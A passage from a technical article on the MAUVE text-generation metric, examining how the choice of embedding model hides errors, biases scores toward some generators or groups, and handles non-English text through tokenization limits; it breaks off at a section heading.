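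Suppose people write about sport and politics equally often, and 10% of their texts on each topic contain a grammatical error. Generator A makes errors at the same rate but writes about sport 90% of the time. Generator B covers both topics equally, but half its texts contain an error. With one cluster for each combination of topic and grammar, both generators score 0.67. If the embedding model separates texts only by topic, A still scores 0.67, but B scores 1. If it separates them only by grammar, A scores 1 and B scores 0.67. All of these scores obey the inequality, but which generator scores higher depends on the embedding model.

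### Where the differences disappear

The loss may not happen when the embedding model compresses a long text into a single list of numbers. *SOL* cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) that the last-token embedding of a left-to-right language model is almost surely injective, which means that different texts get different embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched large collections of prompts and found no two with the same embedding.

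If the embedding function is injective, meaning that no two texts share an embedding, one could in principle recover each text from its embedding. The divergence between the two distributions of embeddings is then the same as between the distributions of texts, at least for texts that fit in the model's window. Information is lost later, mainly in clustering. With 500 clusters, a text's cluster number carries at most 9 bits, while a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry more than 15.

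The embedding model still determines which differences the clustering loses, because k-means groups texts by the distance between their embeddings. Changing a text puts it in a different cluster if its embedding moves a long way, but usually not if the embedding moves only slightly.

GPT-2 Large's last-token embedding changes much more when errors come at the end of a text than at the beginning. *SOL* tested this by corrupting ten tokens in each of 5,000 texts of up to 256 tokens, then measuring the distance between their embeddings and those of a separate set of clean texts, using a version of optimal transport that needs no clusters. The distance was 0.97 before any corruption, 2.55 with random tokens at the beginning, 3.75 with random tokens in the middle, and 23.92 with random tokens at the end. Early errors do change the embedding, but after subtracting the clean baseline, errors at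 the end have about 14.5 times the effect of errors at the beginning.

The texts being clustered also affect which differences the clusters capture. Pimentel and colleagues labelled each cluster with its most common category and used the labels to predict the category of new texts. Clusters built from general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative, at least when there were many clusters, but were poor at predicting author or topic. Clusters built from collections in which author or topic was a main difference predicted those too. The embeddings therefore contained information about author and topic, but k-means had grouped the web text by other features. MAUVE clusters human and generated texts together, so a large difference between them can shape the clusters, but a subtle one may affect them less than the ordinary variation among human texts does.

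### Errors at the beginning and in the middle

Whether the embedding model hides a difference depends most clearly on where in the text the difference occurs. In Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, He and colleagues replaced ten tokens with random ones, or shuffled them, at the start, middle or end. Another 1,000 undamaged paragraphs served as the reference text. The table gives the MAUVE scores with three embedding models.

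| Damage to each text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens, start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens, middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens, end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

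With GPT-2 as the embedding model, random tokens at the start of the text lower the score by 0.012, less than the standard deviation of 0.016 over five runs. The same change at the end lowers the score almost to its minimum.

The true score in this test is close to 0.004 wherever the damage is, because practically no human paragraph contains ten random tokens in a row, so the damaged and human texts hardly overlap. All the scores in the table are above that, as the inequality requires. The scores computed with GPT-2 are close to the true score when the damage is at the end and far above it otherwise, while those computed with ELECTRA are fairly close in nearly every row.

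He and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other tokens when it computes the state at each position. In the samples they examined, GPT-2 Large drew mostly on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa drew heavily on certain positions whether or not they were nearby. The state at GPT-2's final token therefore mostly reflects the end of the text. In 2026, *SOL* reproduced the finding that random tokens at the start of a text leave the GPT-2 version of MAUVE almost unchanged.

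Cutting texts short has a related effect. When He and colleagues remove some tokens from the end of each text, the GPT-2 version gives a much lower score, but removing more makes almost no further difference. This is probably because any cut leaves the text ending mid-sentence, and the final hidden state is similar whether a tenth or a third of the text is missing.

### The last token in real generators

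Artificial errors exaggerate the problem, since no serious generator writes ten random tokens and then returns to normal text. But *SOL* found that the final token also strongly affects the scores of real diffusion models.

When Duo is sampled with a setting that makes its last steps greedy, for example, the final token of its texts varies less than a token from the middle. The entropy falls from 6.32 in the middle to 5.01 at the end, whereas across 5,000 human texts it is about 6.6 in both places. *SOL* weighted the generated texts so that each final token was as common as in human text, without changing the texts themselves. This raised the MAUVE score from 0.492 to 0.591. For Duo with ordinary sampling, whose final tokens were already varied, the score rose only from 0.836 to 0.843.

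Most of the apparent difference in MAUVE between two sizes of the diffusion model ELF depended on the last eight tokens of each text, less than 1% of a 1,024-token text. The two models' scores differed by 0.168, and removing those tokens from every text, human and generated, reduced the gap to 0.024. Two collections of human text scored almost the same against each other before and after the cut (0.965 and 0.962), so the cut hadn't made the measure useless. More than half of the larger model's texts ended in a full stop before the cut, and fewer than 3% did afterwards.

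These results don't show that the corrected scores are right, because odd endings are a real difference from human writing and the weighting also changes how much other features of the texts affect the score. But a reader who saw a gap of 0.168 would probably conclude that one model writes better throughout.

### Averaging over all tokens

Mean pooling is the obvious fix because it lets an error at the start of a text contribute to the embedding directly, but with GPT-2 it may give early errors too much weight. A change to the first token can affect every later token's state, while a change to the last token affects only its own.

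*SOL*'s own measure, which keeps the states at all positions instead of averaging them, provides some evidence for this. With GPT-2 Large, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised the distance from 0.224 to 0.340, but doing the same in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. With Dream, a model that reads in both directions, the two changes had about equal effects.

Mean pooling has another problem, which *SOL* calls saturation. One test inserted the same meaningless string at random places between words, at rates from 1% to 100% of the number of words. A second test shuffled a share of the words. The table compares the MAUVE scores for the two kinds of embedding.

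| Rate | Inserted string, last token | Inserted string, mean pooling | Shuffled words, last token | Shuffled words, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 5% | 0.789 | 0.471 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 0.062 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.456 | 0.018 | 0.356 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

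With mean pooling, the score is almost at its minimum with one inserted string for every ten words, so it hardly distinguishes a text with 10% insertions from one with 100%. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the inserted string into several tokens, so the share of damaged tokens is higher than the insertion rate suggests. The final value of 0.012 is the score that smoothed MAUVE gives when two collections share no clusters.

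The rapid fall makes sense because the inserted string is the same everywhere, so it shifts every text's average embedding in a similar direction. These averages, taken over hundreds of tokens, vary little between texts, so even a moderate shift separates the damaged texts from the human ones. Shuffling changes each text differently, and the score falls later.

By MAUVE's own definition, the low scores from mean pooling are more accurate than the high last-token ones, although *SOL* treats saturation as a fault of mean pooling. At a rate of 10%, a 200-word text contains about twenty nonsense strings, and no human text does. The true score is therefore near the minimum, and the last-token score of 0.656 is too high. The last-token score probably declines more gently because an insertion matters mainly if it falls near the end of a text, and the share of texts with one there rises gradually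 with the rate. No version of MAUVE can distinguish bad text from far worse text once the two collections share no clusters, which happens at a lower insertion rate with mean pooling.

If training reduces a generator's damage from 50% to 20%, the MAUVE score under mean pooling shows no visible improvement. Averaging also discards how the states spread around their mean, so this version of MAUVE can't distinguish two texts with the same average, however much they otherwise differ.

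### Missing articles and reordered sentences

Pimentel and colleagues studied which features of a text matter. They split a set of 5,000 human web texts in half, kept one half as the reference, and altered the other in various ways. For comparison, they measured 2,500 texts generated by GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-2 XL's embedding of the last token in each text.

Pimentel and colleagues found that removing every "a", "an" and "the" from a text had almost no effect on its measured divergence from human text. All five divergences they tried, including MAUVE's, put the article-free text closer to the human reference than GPT-2 XL's output was, although a person would notice the missing articles in the first sentence. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. The researchers think a measure of quality should penalize missing articles more than truncation.

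More severe changes did register. Removing all stopwords (common function words such as "that" and "so") made the text look completely different from the reference, and so did shuffling all the words in each text. One possible reason for the contrast with removing articles is again the last token. Articles make up less than a tenth of English words, so the last ten words of a text typically lose at most one, while stopwords are several times as common.

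The results on coherence are mixed. Pimentel and colleagues swapped the first halves of texts across the collection, so that each second half followed the beginning of a different text. The divergences rose, which suggests that the clusters reflect coherence to some extent. Tianxing He and colleagues made a subtler change, switching pairs of sentences within a paragraph and leaving the final sentence in place. The MAUVE score fell steadily as they switched more sentences when they used ELECTRA embeddings, but not when they used GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings, even when the order of events no longer made sense.

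These two findings are compatible. A change of subject halfway through a text is a cruder fault than sentences in the wrong order, and a model can detect it from vocabulary alone. Together, the findings suggest that the default version of MAUVE captures whether a text stays on its subject better than whether it makes sense from one sentence to the next.

ELECTRA is an exception on articles as well. He et al. found that it penalizes missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than the other versions do, perhaps too heavily. This is probably because ELECTRA was trained to detect replaced words.

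Models trained to represent meaning are less sensitive to word order than GPT-2 Large. *SOL* tested three of them, GTE, E5 and BGE, using its own distance rather than MAUVE. Shuffling 1% of the words raised the squared distance by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2% to 6% with these three. This is desirable for a search engine, since a document with two words out of place is still about the same thing, but in an evaluation it hides a difference between P and Q.

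### Text the embedding model never reads

Differences past the embedding model's token limit are hidden completely, because the model never receives that text. The default version of MAUVE reads up to 1,024 tokens, but researchers who make synthetic text under differential privacy often replace GPT-2 with a smaller sentence-embedding model. In *ACTG-ARL*, a paper on this kind of synthetic text, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) list how many tokens five common sentence-embedding models read by default. They test their own method on scientific abstracts, which average about 300 tokens, and clinical notes, which average about 450. The last two columns below give the share of an average-length text from each collection that each model would read.

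| Embedding model | Tokens read | Share of an abstract | Share of a clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-xl | 256 | 85% | 57% |
| sentence-t5-base | 256 | 85% | 57% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 | 85% | 57% |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 128 | 43% | 28% |
| stsb-roberta-base-v2 | 75 | 25% | 17% |

The last model would give a text the same embedding even if everything from the 76th token on were gibberish. This is the reverse of the GPT-2 problem, where the end of a text counts for too much. Ignoring the later tokens is also likely to make generators look better than they are, because that is usually where generated writing has drifted furthest.

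The software doesn't prominently indicate when the embedding model has read only part of a text. A user who sets MAUVE's maximum length to 1,024 tokens but supplies embeddings from another model gets a score based only on the text that model read. For their evaluation, Hu and colleagues chose two models trained on scientific and medical text. Each reads up to 512 tokens, which is enough for about 95% of the abstracts.

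### Higher scores from weaker models

Hu and colleagues also computed MAUVE for one synthetic data set with several embedding models. The scores were higher with weaker models, such as stsb-roberta-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, than with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which is much larger and more recent. They conclude that weak embedding models can inflate the score and obscure real differences in quality.

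The data-processing inequality guarantees this only when the coarser representation can be computed from the finer one. The first 75 tokens of a text can be computed from the first 256, so shortening the openings from 256 tokens to 75 can't increase the divergence between human and generated openings. Likewise, merging two clusters into one can't lower the score.

Two embedding models usually group the texts differently, so one model's 500 clusters are rarely a merged version of the other's. Even if the larger model's embeddings were injective, so that one could compute any other embedding from them, the guarantee would cover the embeddings but not the clusters.

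In tests by He and colleagues, which embedding model gave the higher score depended on the fault in the text. With shuffled tokens at the start, GPT-2 gave a score of 0.916 and RoBERTa 0.342. With shuffled tokens at the end, GPT-2 gave 0.020 and RoBERTa 0.242. Neither model is therefore a coarser version of the other. A strong embedding model could give a higher score than a weak one to a generator whose main fault the weak model represents well.

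With enough data, every embedding model's score is at or above the true value, so for a fixed pair of collections the lowest score is the closest to it. If Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores lower than the other models by more than sampling noise can explain, it captures a real difference between the collections that they miss. That doesn't make it better for ranking generators, since the difference could be trivial, such as a punctuation habit. The comparison also doesn't show why the weaker models score higher, because they differ from Qwen3-Embedding-4B both in how much text they process and in how well they represent it.

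### Is it better to ignore surface errors?

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that embeddings suit strong generators, which is an argument for hiding surface differences. Such generators rarely make grammatical mistakes, so a measure that ignores the surface can mainly reflect coherence and other properties that still vary.

This defence is partly right. With only 500 clusters, every cluster that k-means uses to separate texts by formatting or sentence length leaves one fewer for differences that readers care about. But if generators make no surface errors, a measure that is sensitive to such errors loses nothing, because there are none to detect. The defence works only if good generators still differ from people on the surface in ways that don't matter.

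MAUVE's default embedding, taken from GPT-2's last token, is highly sensitive to some surface features, such as whether a text ends in a full stop, but fairly insensitive to the order of sentences, which affects coherence.

Human ratings allow a rough test of whether ignoring surface errors helps. If it does, scores from ELECTRA, which penalizes missing articles most, should correlate least with the ratings. He et al. computed the Spearman correlations for the eight GPT-2 generators in the 2021 human study.

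| Embedding model | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.881 |
| RoBERTa | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.881 |
| ELECTRA | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

Rankings based on ELECTRA embeddings match human judgments best on all three questions. This is weak evidence against the defence, because the difference between 0.976 and 0.952 amounts to one more swapped pair of neighbours in the ranking. The success of averaged GloVe word vectors, which capture only vocabulary, is also evidence against it.

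MAUVE is now used most to evaluate diffusion language models, and the premise that generators no longer make surface errors is also doubtful for them. These models choose many tokens in parallel, so neighbouring words are more likely not to fit together. In *SOL*'s benchmark, real web text has a generative perplexity of 14.9, compared with 59.4 for MDLM's output and 76.9 for Duo's. Many small local errors would be expected to produce high perplexity, though it can have other causes.

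Pimentel and colleagues warn that people could exploit whatever the clusters ignore. A team can do this unintentionally by trying fifty sampling settings and keeping the one with the highest MAUVE score. That selects both for better text and for faults the embedding model doesn't detect. With the default embedding, most of that selection acts on the last few words.

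## Whether an embedding model favours certain generators or writers

An embedding model may hide more faults in some texts than in others, depending on whether the text comes from that model or a close relative, how common its topic was in the model's training data, and which social group's language it uses.

### Text from the same model

MAUVE uses only a text's embedding, not the probability that the embedding model gives the text. Using GPT-2 Large as the embedding model can therefore raise the score of GPT-2 Large's own text only if the embeddings place that text among human texts more often than they should. This could happen if the same weakness affects both the model's writing and its embeddings. For example, a model that can't keep track of a story's characters will mix them up in the stories it writes, and its embeddings may not reflect the error.

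The opposite bias, against the embedding model's own text, is also possible. The state at a text's last token determines the model's probabilities for the next token, so it contains information about how confident the model is in its prediction. If GPT-2 Large is usually more confident after its own text than after human text, k-means could separate the two, which would lower the score.

In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues looked for self-favouring in news articles. The human articles came from RealNews, the collection that Grover learned from, and the generators were Grover and GPT-2 in various sizes and with various decoding methods. They scored every generator twice, once with embeddings from Grover Large and once with embeddings from GPT-2 Large. As evidence of bias, they looked for a reversal in which each model's embeddings put its own family closer to human news:

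$$M_{\text{Grover}}(P, Q_{\text{Grover}}) > M_{\text{Grover}}(P, Q_{\text{GPT-2}}) \quad\text{but}\quad M_{\text{GPT-2}}(P, Q_{\text{Grover}}) < M_{\text{GPT-2}}(P, Q_{\text{GPT-2}})$$

Here M is the MAUVE score and its subscript is the embedding model. Pillutla and colleagues found no such reversal and concluded that there was no evidence of bias. Both sets of embeddings put Grover's articles closer to real news at every model size and with every decoding method, in line with the correlation of 0.971 between the two sets of scores.

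This test could have detected only a bias large enough to outweigh the difference in quality. That difference is large, because Grover specialises in news. Suppose unbiased embeddings would give Grover 0.90 and GPT-2 0.70. If GPT-2's embeddings added 0.10 to the score of GPT-2's text, Grover would still win and the ranking might not change. Detecting a bias of that size would require comparing two model families of nearly equal quality.

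The two models are also similar. Both read English from left to right, and GPT-2's training data probably included a lot of news, since its open reproduction, OpenWebText, does. If both models' embeddings fail to capture the same faults, those faults will go undetected in text from both families, and swapping one model for the other won't reveal them.

### Why generative perplexity is more exposed

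Self-favouring is much easier to show for generative perplexity, which measures how predictable text is to a fixed scoring model. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, *SOL* reports 12.5 for text from GPT-2 Small, 11.4 for Medium, 7.5 for Large and 8.5 for XL, so GPT-2 Large rates its own text above that of the bigger XL.

When MAUVE uses GPT-2 Large's embeddings instead, XL scores higher than Large (0.908 against 0.878 with ancestral sampling). *SOL*'s own distance also ranks XL first when it uses GPT-2 Large's states. The texts differ between these experiments, but the results are probably better evidence than the Grover test that embedding models don't strongly favour their own text, because Large and XL are much closer in quality than Grover and GPT-2 are on news.

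The difference comes from the term KL(Q‖R) in the formula for generative perplexity, where Q is the generator and R is the scoring model. This term is zero if Q is R and positive for every other generator, even one that differs from R by being closer to human text. For a perfect imitation of human writing, it would be KL(P‖R), where P is the distribution of human text. MAUVE compares Q with P, and the embedding model only determines which differences between them count. With enough data, a perfect imitation scores 1 whatever the embedding model.

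The gap between 7.5 and 8.5 doesn't prove self-favouring on its own, because XL's text could be more varied and so have a larger entropy H(Q), the other term in the formula. He et al. tested this more cleanly by changing the scorer. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia, had each continue Wikipedia passages with top-k sampling (k = 50), and scored the results with the original models and with OPT-2.7B, a larger model from another family. The table gives the perplexities.

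| Source of text | Scored by GPT-2 Small | Scored by GPT-2 Medium | Scored by GPT-2 Large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 Large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

GPT-2 Small's text scores best when GPT-2 Small does the scoring and worst when any of the other models does. Variety can't explain this, because a generator's entropy is the same whichever model does the scoring. Each generator also predicts its own text better than the other models do. Even the far larger OPT-2.7B predicts GPT-2 Medium's text less well than GPT-2 Medium does.

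He and colleagues found the same pattern for summaries, using two sizes each of BART and T5, models that turn one text into another. Each of the four scorers gave its highest score to summaries from the model it was based on. He and colleagues also say the bias extends to other sizes in the same family, which is clear for BART but not for T5. T5-small scored summaries from BART-base slightly higher than those from T5-base.

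According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), large language models that act as judges have a similar bias, for example when GPT-4 rates systems built on GPT-4. The paper recommends leaving out any judge that shares its lineage with a system under test. The same precaution is sensible when choosing an embedding model for MAUVE, and it takes little extra work because the generated texts stay the same and only the embeddings need recomputing.

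### Newer generators and embedding models

The 2026 benchmark in *SOL* allows a test on more recent models, although it uses *SOL*'s own distance instead of MAUVE. It scores each generator with embeddings from GPT-2 Large, OLMo 2 (a newer left-to-right model) and Dream (itself a diffusion language model).

Two of the generators, a variant of the diffusion model ELF and a faster model that learned from it, work in a space of embeddings from GPT-2 Large, so they are unusually exposed to self-favouring. In the published scores, they don't rank higher with GPT-2 Large's embeddings than with Dream's, as they should if GPT-2 Large favoured them. The benchmark has 36 combinations of model and sampling settings that share the same kind of reference text, and ten of them belong to these two generators. Those ten have an average rank of 26.5 with GPT-2 Large and 26.4 with Dream, and none moves by more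 than two places.

Embedding models also do not seem to favour generators that share their design. With embeddings from Dream, a diffusion model, a left-to-right generator scores closer to human text than the diffusion model LDDM-U (22.2 against 24.2, where lower is closer). With embeddings from GPT-2 Large and OLMo 2, which are left-to-right models, LDDM-U scores closer. This is the opposite of what such a preference would produce, though it is based on a single pair of generators.

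### Machine text in search engines

The generators in these tests are small research models. The most relevant evidence on text from large chat models comes from search, where embedding models rank documents by how close they are to a query. Researchers have found that these models often rank a document rewritten by a language model above the human original, even when the two have the same meaning.

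Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attribute retrieval models' preference for machine text to its predictability. Machine text usually has lower perplexity, and they argue that the models learned from human text alone to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, attribute the preference to later training instead. In their tests, embedding models without supervised training for search had no uniform preference between human and machine versions of two document collections. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries with relevant passages, consistently shifted the rankings towards machine text, and fine-tuning on machine text did so strongly.

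Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation directly by reattaching a language-modelling output layer to the fine-tuned models. Perplexity agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Training is therefore the better explanation for the models they studied, though perplexity could still matter in others.

An embedding model that ranks machine text first in a search engine wouldn't necessarily favour it in MAUVE, which has no query. If the model places machine text in a different region from human text with the same meaning, k-means can separate the two, which lowers the score. The score would drop most for generators with the strongest machine style, though that style is at least a real difference from human writing.

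### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

An embedding model trained on little text about a topic may give all texts on that topic similar embeddings. Suppose people write about football and beekeeping equally often, but the embedding model was trained on a lot of text about football and little about beekeeping. Sensible and nonsensical football texts fall into separate clusters, but all beekeeping texts fall into one. A generator that writes nonsense in half of its football texts then has a MAUVE score of 0.62, while one that writes nonsense in half of its beekeeping texts scores 1.

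The Grover test is weak evidence on this, because news was probably a familiar topic for both embedding models. In another experiment, *SOL* used news about world affairs and sport as the reference text. Its distance measure rose steadily as sport articles were removed from the comparison set, and also as business and science articles were added. The distance should rise when the mix of topics changes, but this doesn't show whether the embeddings represent some topics in more detail than others. A direct test would be to damage texts on common and rare topics in the same way and compare how far the score falls for each.

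Caution is warranted with specialised text until someone runs such a test on the model in question. Hu and colleagues' choice of scientific and medical embedding models for abstracts and clinical notes makes sense for this reason as well as for the longer inputs.

### Social groups

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore is Unfair*, studied social bias in measures that compare a generated sentence with a reference sentence. They built pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for a social group and scored both against the same neutral reference. In one reference, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk because the clerk needs one. The two candidates replace the second mention of the clerk with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't reveal the clerk's gender, so the scores should be equal. But BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, gives 70.1 for "she" and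 38.9 for "he" on a scale from 0 to 100.

They used 396 such pairs for gender, and between 62 and 179 each for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The bias of a measure is the average gap between the two scores s₁ and s₂ in a pair, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_{i,1} - s_{i,2}|$$

For gender, the gap was 7 to 21 points for five measures based on language models and less than 1.3 points for five older measures based on matching words or characters. Sun and colleagues report that the model-based measures are generally more biased on all six attributes, but the results for race are mixed. METEOR, one of the older measures, had a larger gap for race (2.79) than BERTScore (2.59), PRISM (1.97) or BARTScore (1.67).

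They also calculated a signed gender gap, which is positive when the stereotypical sentence scores higher and negative when the other one does, so that opposite gaps cancel. (BLEURT's gap is above 21 in this table because the figures come from a version with a different underlying model.)

| Measure | Signed gender gap | Gender gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 7.92 | 27.08 |
| BERTScore | 4.43 | 6.99 |
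| BARTScore | 3.54 | 9.47 |
| MoverScore | 1.67 | 13.24 |
| PRISM | 1.31 | 7.13 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 1.08 |

All of these measures score single texts, and their bias would carry over to MAUVE only under two conditions. First, changing a word would have to move a text's embedding into another cluster, which is less likely for a text of several hundred words than for a single sentence. Second, the shifts would have to go mostly in one direction, since texts that trade places between two clusters leave the histogram unchanged. The signed gap is therefore a better guide than the unsigned gap, and for MoverScore it is only an eighth as large.

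Finally, the generator would have to differ from human writers in how often it mentions the group. If both mention it equally often and in similar texts, both histograms shift in the same way and the score stays the same. If they differ, a lower score is correct. The score becomes unfair when the embeddings reflect the difference for one group but not for another, so that leaving out women lowers a generator's score but leaving out men doesn't.

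Sun and colleagues replaced the BERT model inside BERTScore with a version trained on data with gendered words swapped. This cut BERTScore's gender gap from 4.39 to 2.09 and barely changed its correlation with human ratings of translations (0.796 to 0.794). Computing MAUVE with both versions of BERT would show how much the gender bias affects MAUVE scores and whether it changes the ranking of generators.

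These experiments concern text about social groups rather than text written by their members. An embedding model might put good dialect writing in the same cluster as standard English full of errors. A generator could then replace the dialect with errors without lowering its score.

MAUVE gives small groups of texts little weight, even with perfect embeddings. Suppose 5% of the human texts are in a dialect that a generator never uses, and the generator matches the other 95% exactly. Even if the embeddings separate the dialect completely, the generator still scores 0.97. A perfect generator would score about the same at the default settings because of sampling noise alone. Scoring the dialect texts separately is a better way to find out how a generator handles the dialect.

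### How image features misjudged diffusion models

Image researchers have found an embedding model that put a class of generators at a disadvantage. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 41 image generators trained on four data sets. More than 1,000 participants gave 207,000 responses, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. A generator counted as more realistic the more often people were wrong about its images.

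Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four data sets and did about as well as the other leading types on the fourth, a set of faces, but the Fréchet Inception Distance often ranked them below generative adversarial networks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the Inception network with DINOv2, a newer image model trained without labels, the same distance agreed much better with people's judgements. Other distances gave nearly the same rankings when the embedding model was held fixed, so the main problem was the embeddings.

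Inception was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and heat maps show that its embeddings still depend on those categories. In pictures of faces, the regions that mattered most were typically outside the face, while in pictures of bedrooms a single object dominated. This is the closest evidence for the topic bias described above. Training on more topics may not be enough to remove that bias, because ConvNeXt, a modern classifier trained on a larger data set with more categories, had a similarly narrow focus.

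Repetitiveness is also unlikely to explain the diffusion models' low rank. Ratings of single images don't show it, but Stein and colleagues measured the variety of images within each category. GigaGAN, an adversarial network, was further from the variety of real images than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better Inception distance. The measurement used DINOv2 embeddings, so it partly relies on the model it is meant to support.

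Inception is not related to any of the generators whose scores it distorted, so an embedding model can be biased against one type of generator without favouring its own text. A test like the one with Grover and GPT-2 would miss this bias. Exposing it required human ratings of several types of generator.

It is unclear whether MAUVE has a similar fault. GPT-2 learned by predicting ordinary text without labels, which is closer to how DINOv2 learned than to how Inception did. *SOL* found that, on the eight GPT-2 generators from the 2021 human study, replacing GPT-2 Large with OLMo 2 or Dream in MAUVE raised the worst-case correlation for human-likeness only from 0.857 to 0.881, equivalent to swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking. But these generators are all of one type, so they can't reveal a bias between types. Testing for one would take a large human study of long texts from both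 diffusion and left-to-right models, which is harder to run than the image study because people have to read each text.

Choosing an embedding model by its agreement with such ratings risks neglecting variety. The ratings in the image study measured only realism, and Stein and colleagues note that the DINOv2 distance gives realism more weight than variety. One generator scored very well with settings that made its images more realistic but less varied. A text embedding model chosen this way could likewise detect Type I errors well but Type II errors poorly.

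## Non-English text and English-dominated embedding models

GPT-2 Large, MAUVE's default embedding model, was trained almost entirely on English text. The mauve-text package will still return a score for two collections in Hindi or Russian, but whether that score is meaningful depends on how much of each text fits in the model's context window and which differences between the texts the embeddings reflect.

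### English web pages and byte tokens

Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) built GPT-2's training set from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They removed non-English pages. A language detector found only 10 MB of French in the remaining 40 GB of text, or 0.025%. The examples they print are mostly French phrases quoted in English articles.

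This was enough for the largest GPT-2 to learn a little French. It translated French into English with a BLEU score of 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system of the time that also learned without translated examples. From English into French it scored only 5. French is also a favourable case because it shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with English.

The tokenizer favours English too. Its vocabulary consists of the 256 possible byte values plus longer tokens built by repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together. It can therefore encode text in any language, but nearly all of its longer tokens are pieces of English. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Hindi letter or Chinese character three. The Bulgarian word for "why", защо, has four letters but takes six GPT-2 tokens, because two of the letters need two tokens each.

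Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, counted 195 three-byte characters in GPT-2's vocabulary and 9,254 in that of Multilingual BERT, a Google model for about a hundred languages. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, found that an average GPT-2 token covers 1.7 bytes of Hindi, little more than half a letter, and that a Hindi word takes about 7.5 tokens. An average token in Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, covers 9.3 bytes of Hindi, 5.5 times as many. On English, the newer tokenizers cover less than 10% more bytes per token than GPT-2's.

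### How much of a text fits

Gubler cautions against comparing tokens per word between languages, because a word isn't the same unit in each. Comparing translations of the same sentences is fairer. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) used 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English version and called the ratio the tokenization premium.

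The table gives some of the premiums Petrov and colleagues found for GPT-2 and for XLM-R, a multilingual model. The middle column shows how much text fits in GPT-2's 1,024-token window, measured by the length of the equivalent English text.

| Language | GPT-2 premium | Text in 1,024 GPT-2 tokens (English words) | XLM-R premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 760 | 1.00 |
| Italian | 2.01 | 380 | 1.19 |
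| Japanese | 3.00 | 250 | 1.11 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 240 | 0.97 |
| Arabic | 4.40 | 170 | 1.18 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 140 | 1.16 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 18.76 | 40 | 4.43 |

Churchill and Skiena report that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 7.51 times as many tokens for Hindi as for the equivalent English text, 9.70 times as many for Bengali and 15.71 times as many for Tamil. If an English text just fills GPT-2's context window, only about 13% of its Hindi translation fits, and the score doesn't reflect the rest.

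The human-written opening also takes up more of the window. The 35-token opening in the web-text experiments of Pillutla and colleagues fills about 3% of it. The same opening in Hindi would take about 263 tokens, so people would have written a quarter of the text that GPT-2 processes from each "generated" document. Limiting the opening to 35 tokens in every language isn't a good solution either, because 35 tokens of Hindi is fewer than five words.

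Switching to another English-dominated model helps only somewhat. RoBERTa splits text into almost exactly as many tokens as GPT-2 does. OLMo 2, which *SOL* tested as a replacement for GPT-2 Large, uses 4.83 times as many tokens for Hindi as for equivalent English text, and 15.33 times as many for Shan.

A low premium can mean that the tokenizer is discarding text. Churchill and Skiena give T5, an older Google model, a premium of 0.29 for simplified Chinese, almost certainly because T5 replaces most of the text with its "unknown" token. They suggest that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but by their own count it has only ten three-byte characters, and practically all Chinese characters take three bytes. Petrov and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out languages in which a tokenizer fails on more than 10% of the characters. For Flan-T5, a later version of T5, this excluded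 42% of the languages.

This matters for MAUVE because some researchers use it with sentence-t5, an embedding model built on T5. With that model, a good Chinese text and a random string of Chinese characters could get nearly the same embedding. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because its byte-level tokens preserve all the text that fits in its context window.

### What the clusters probably follow

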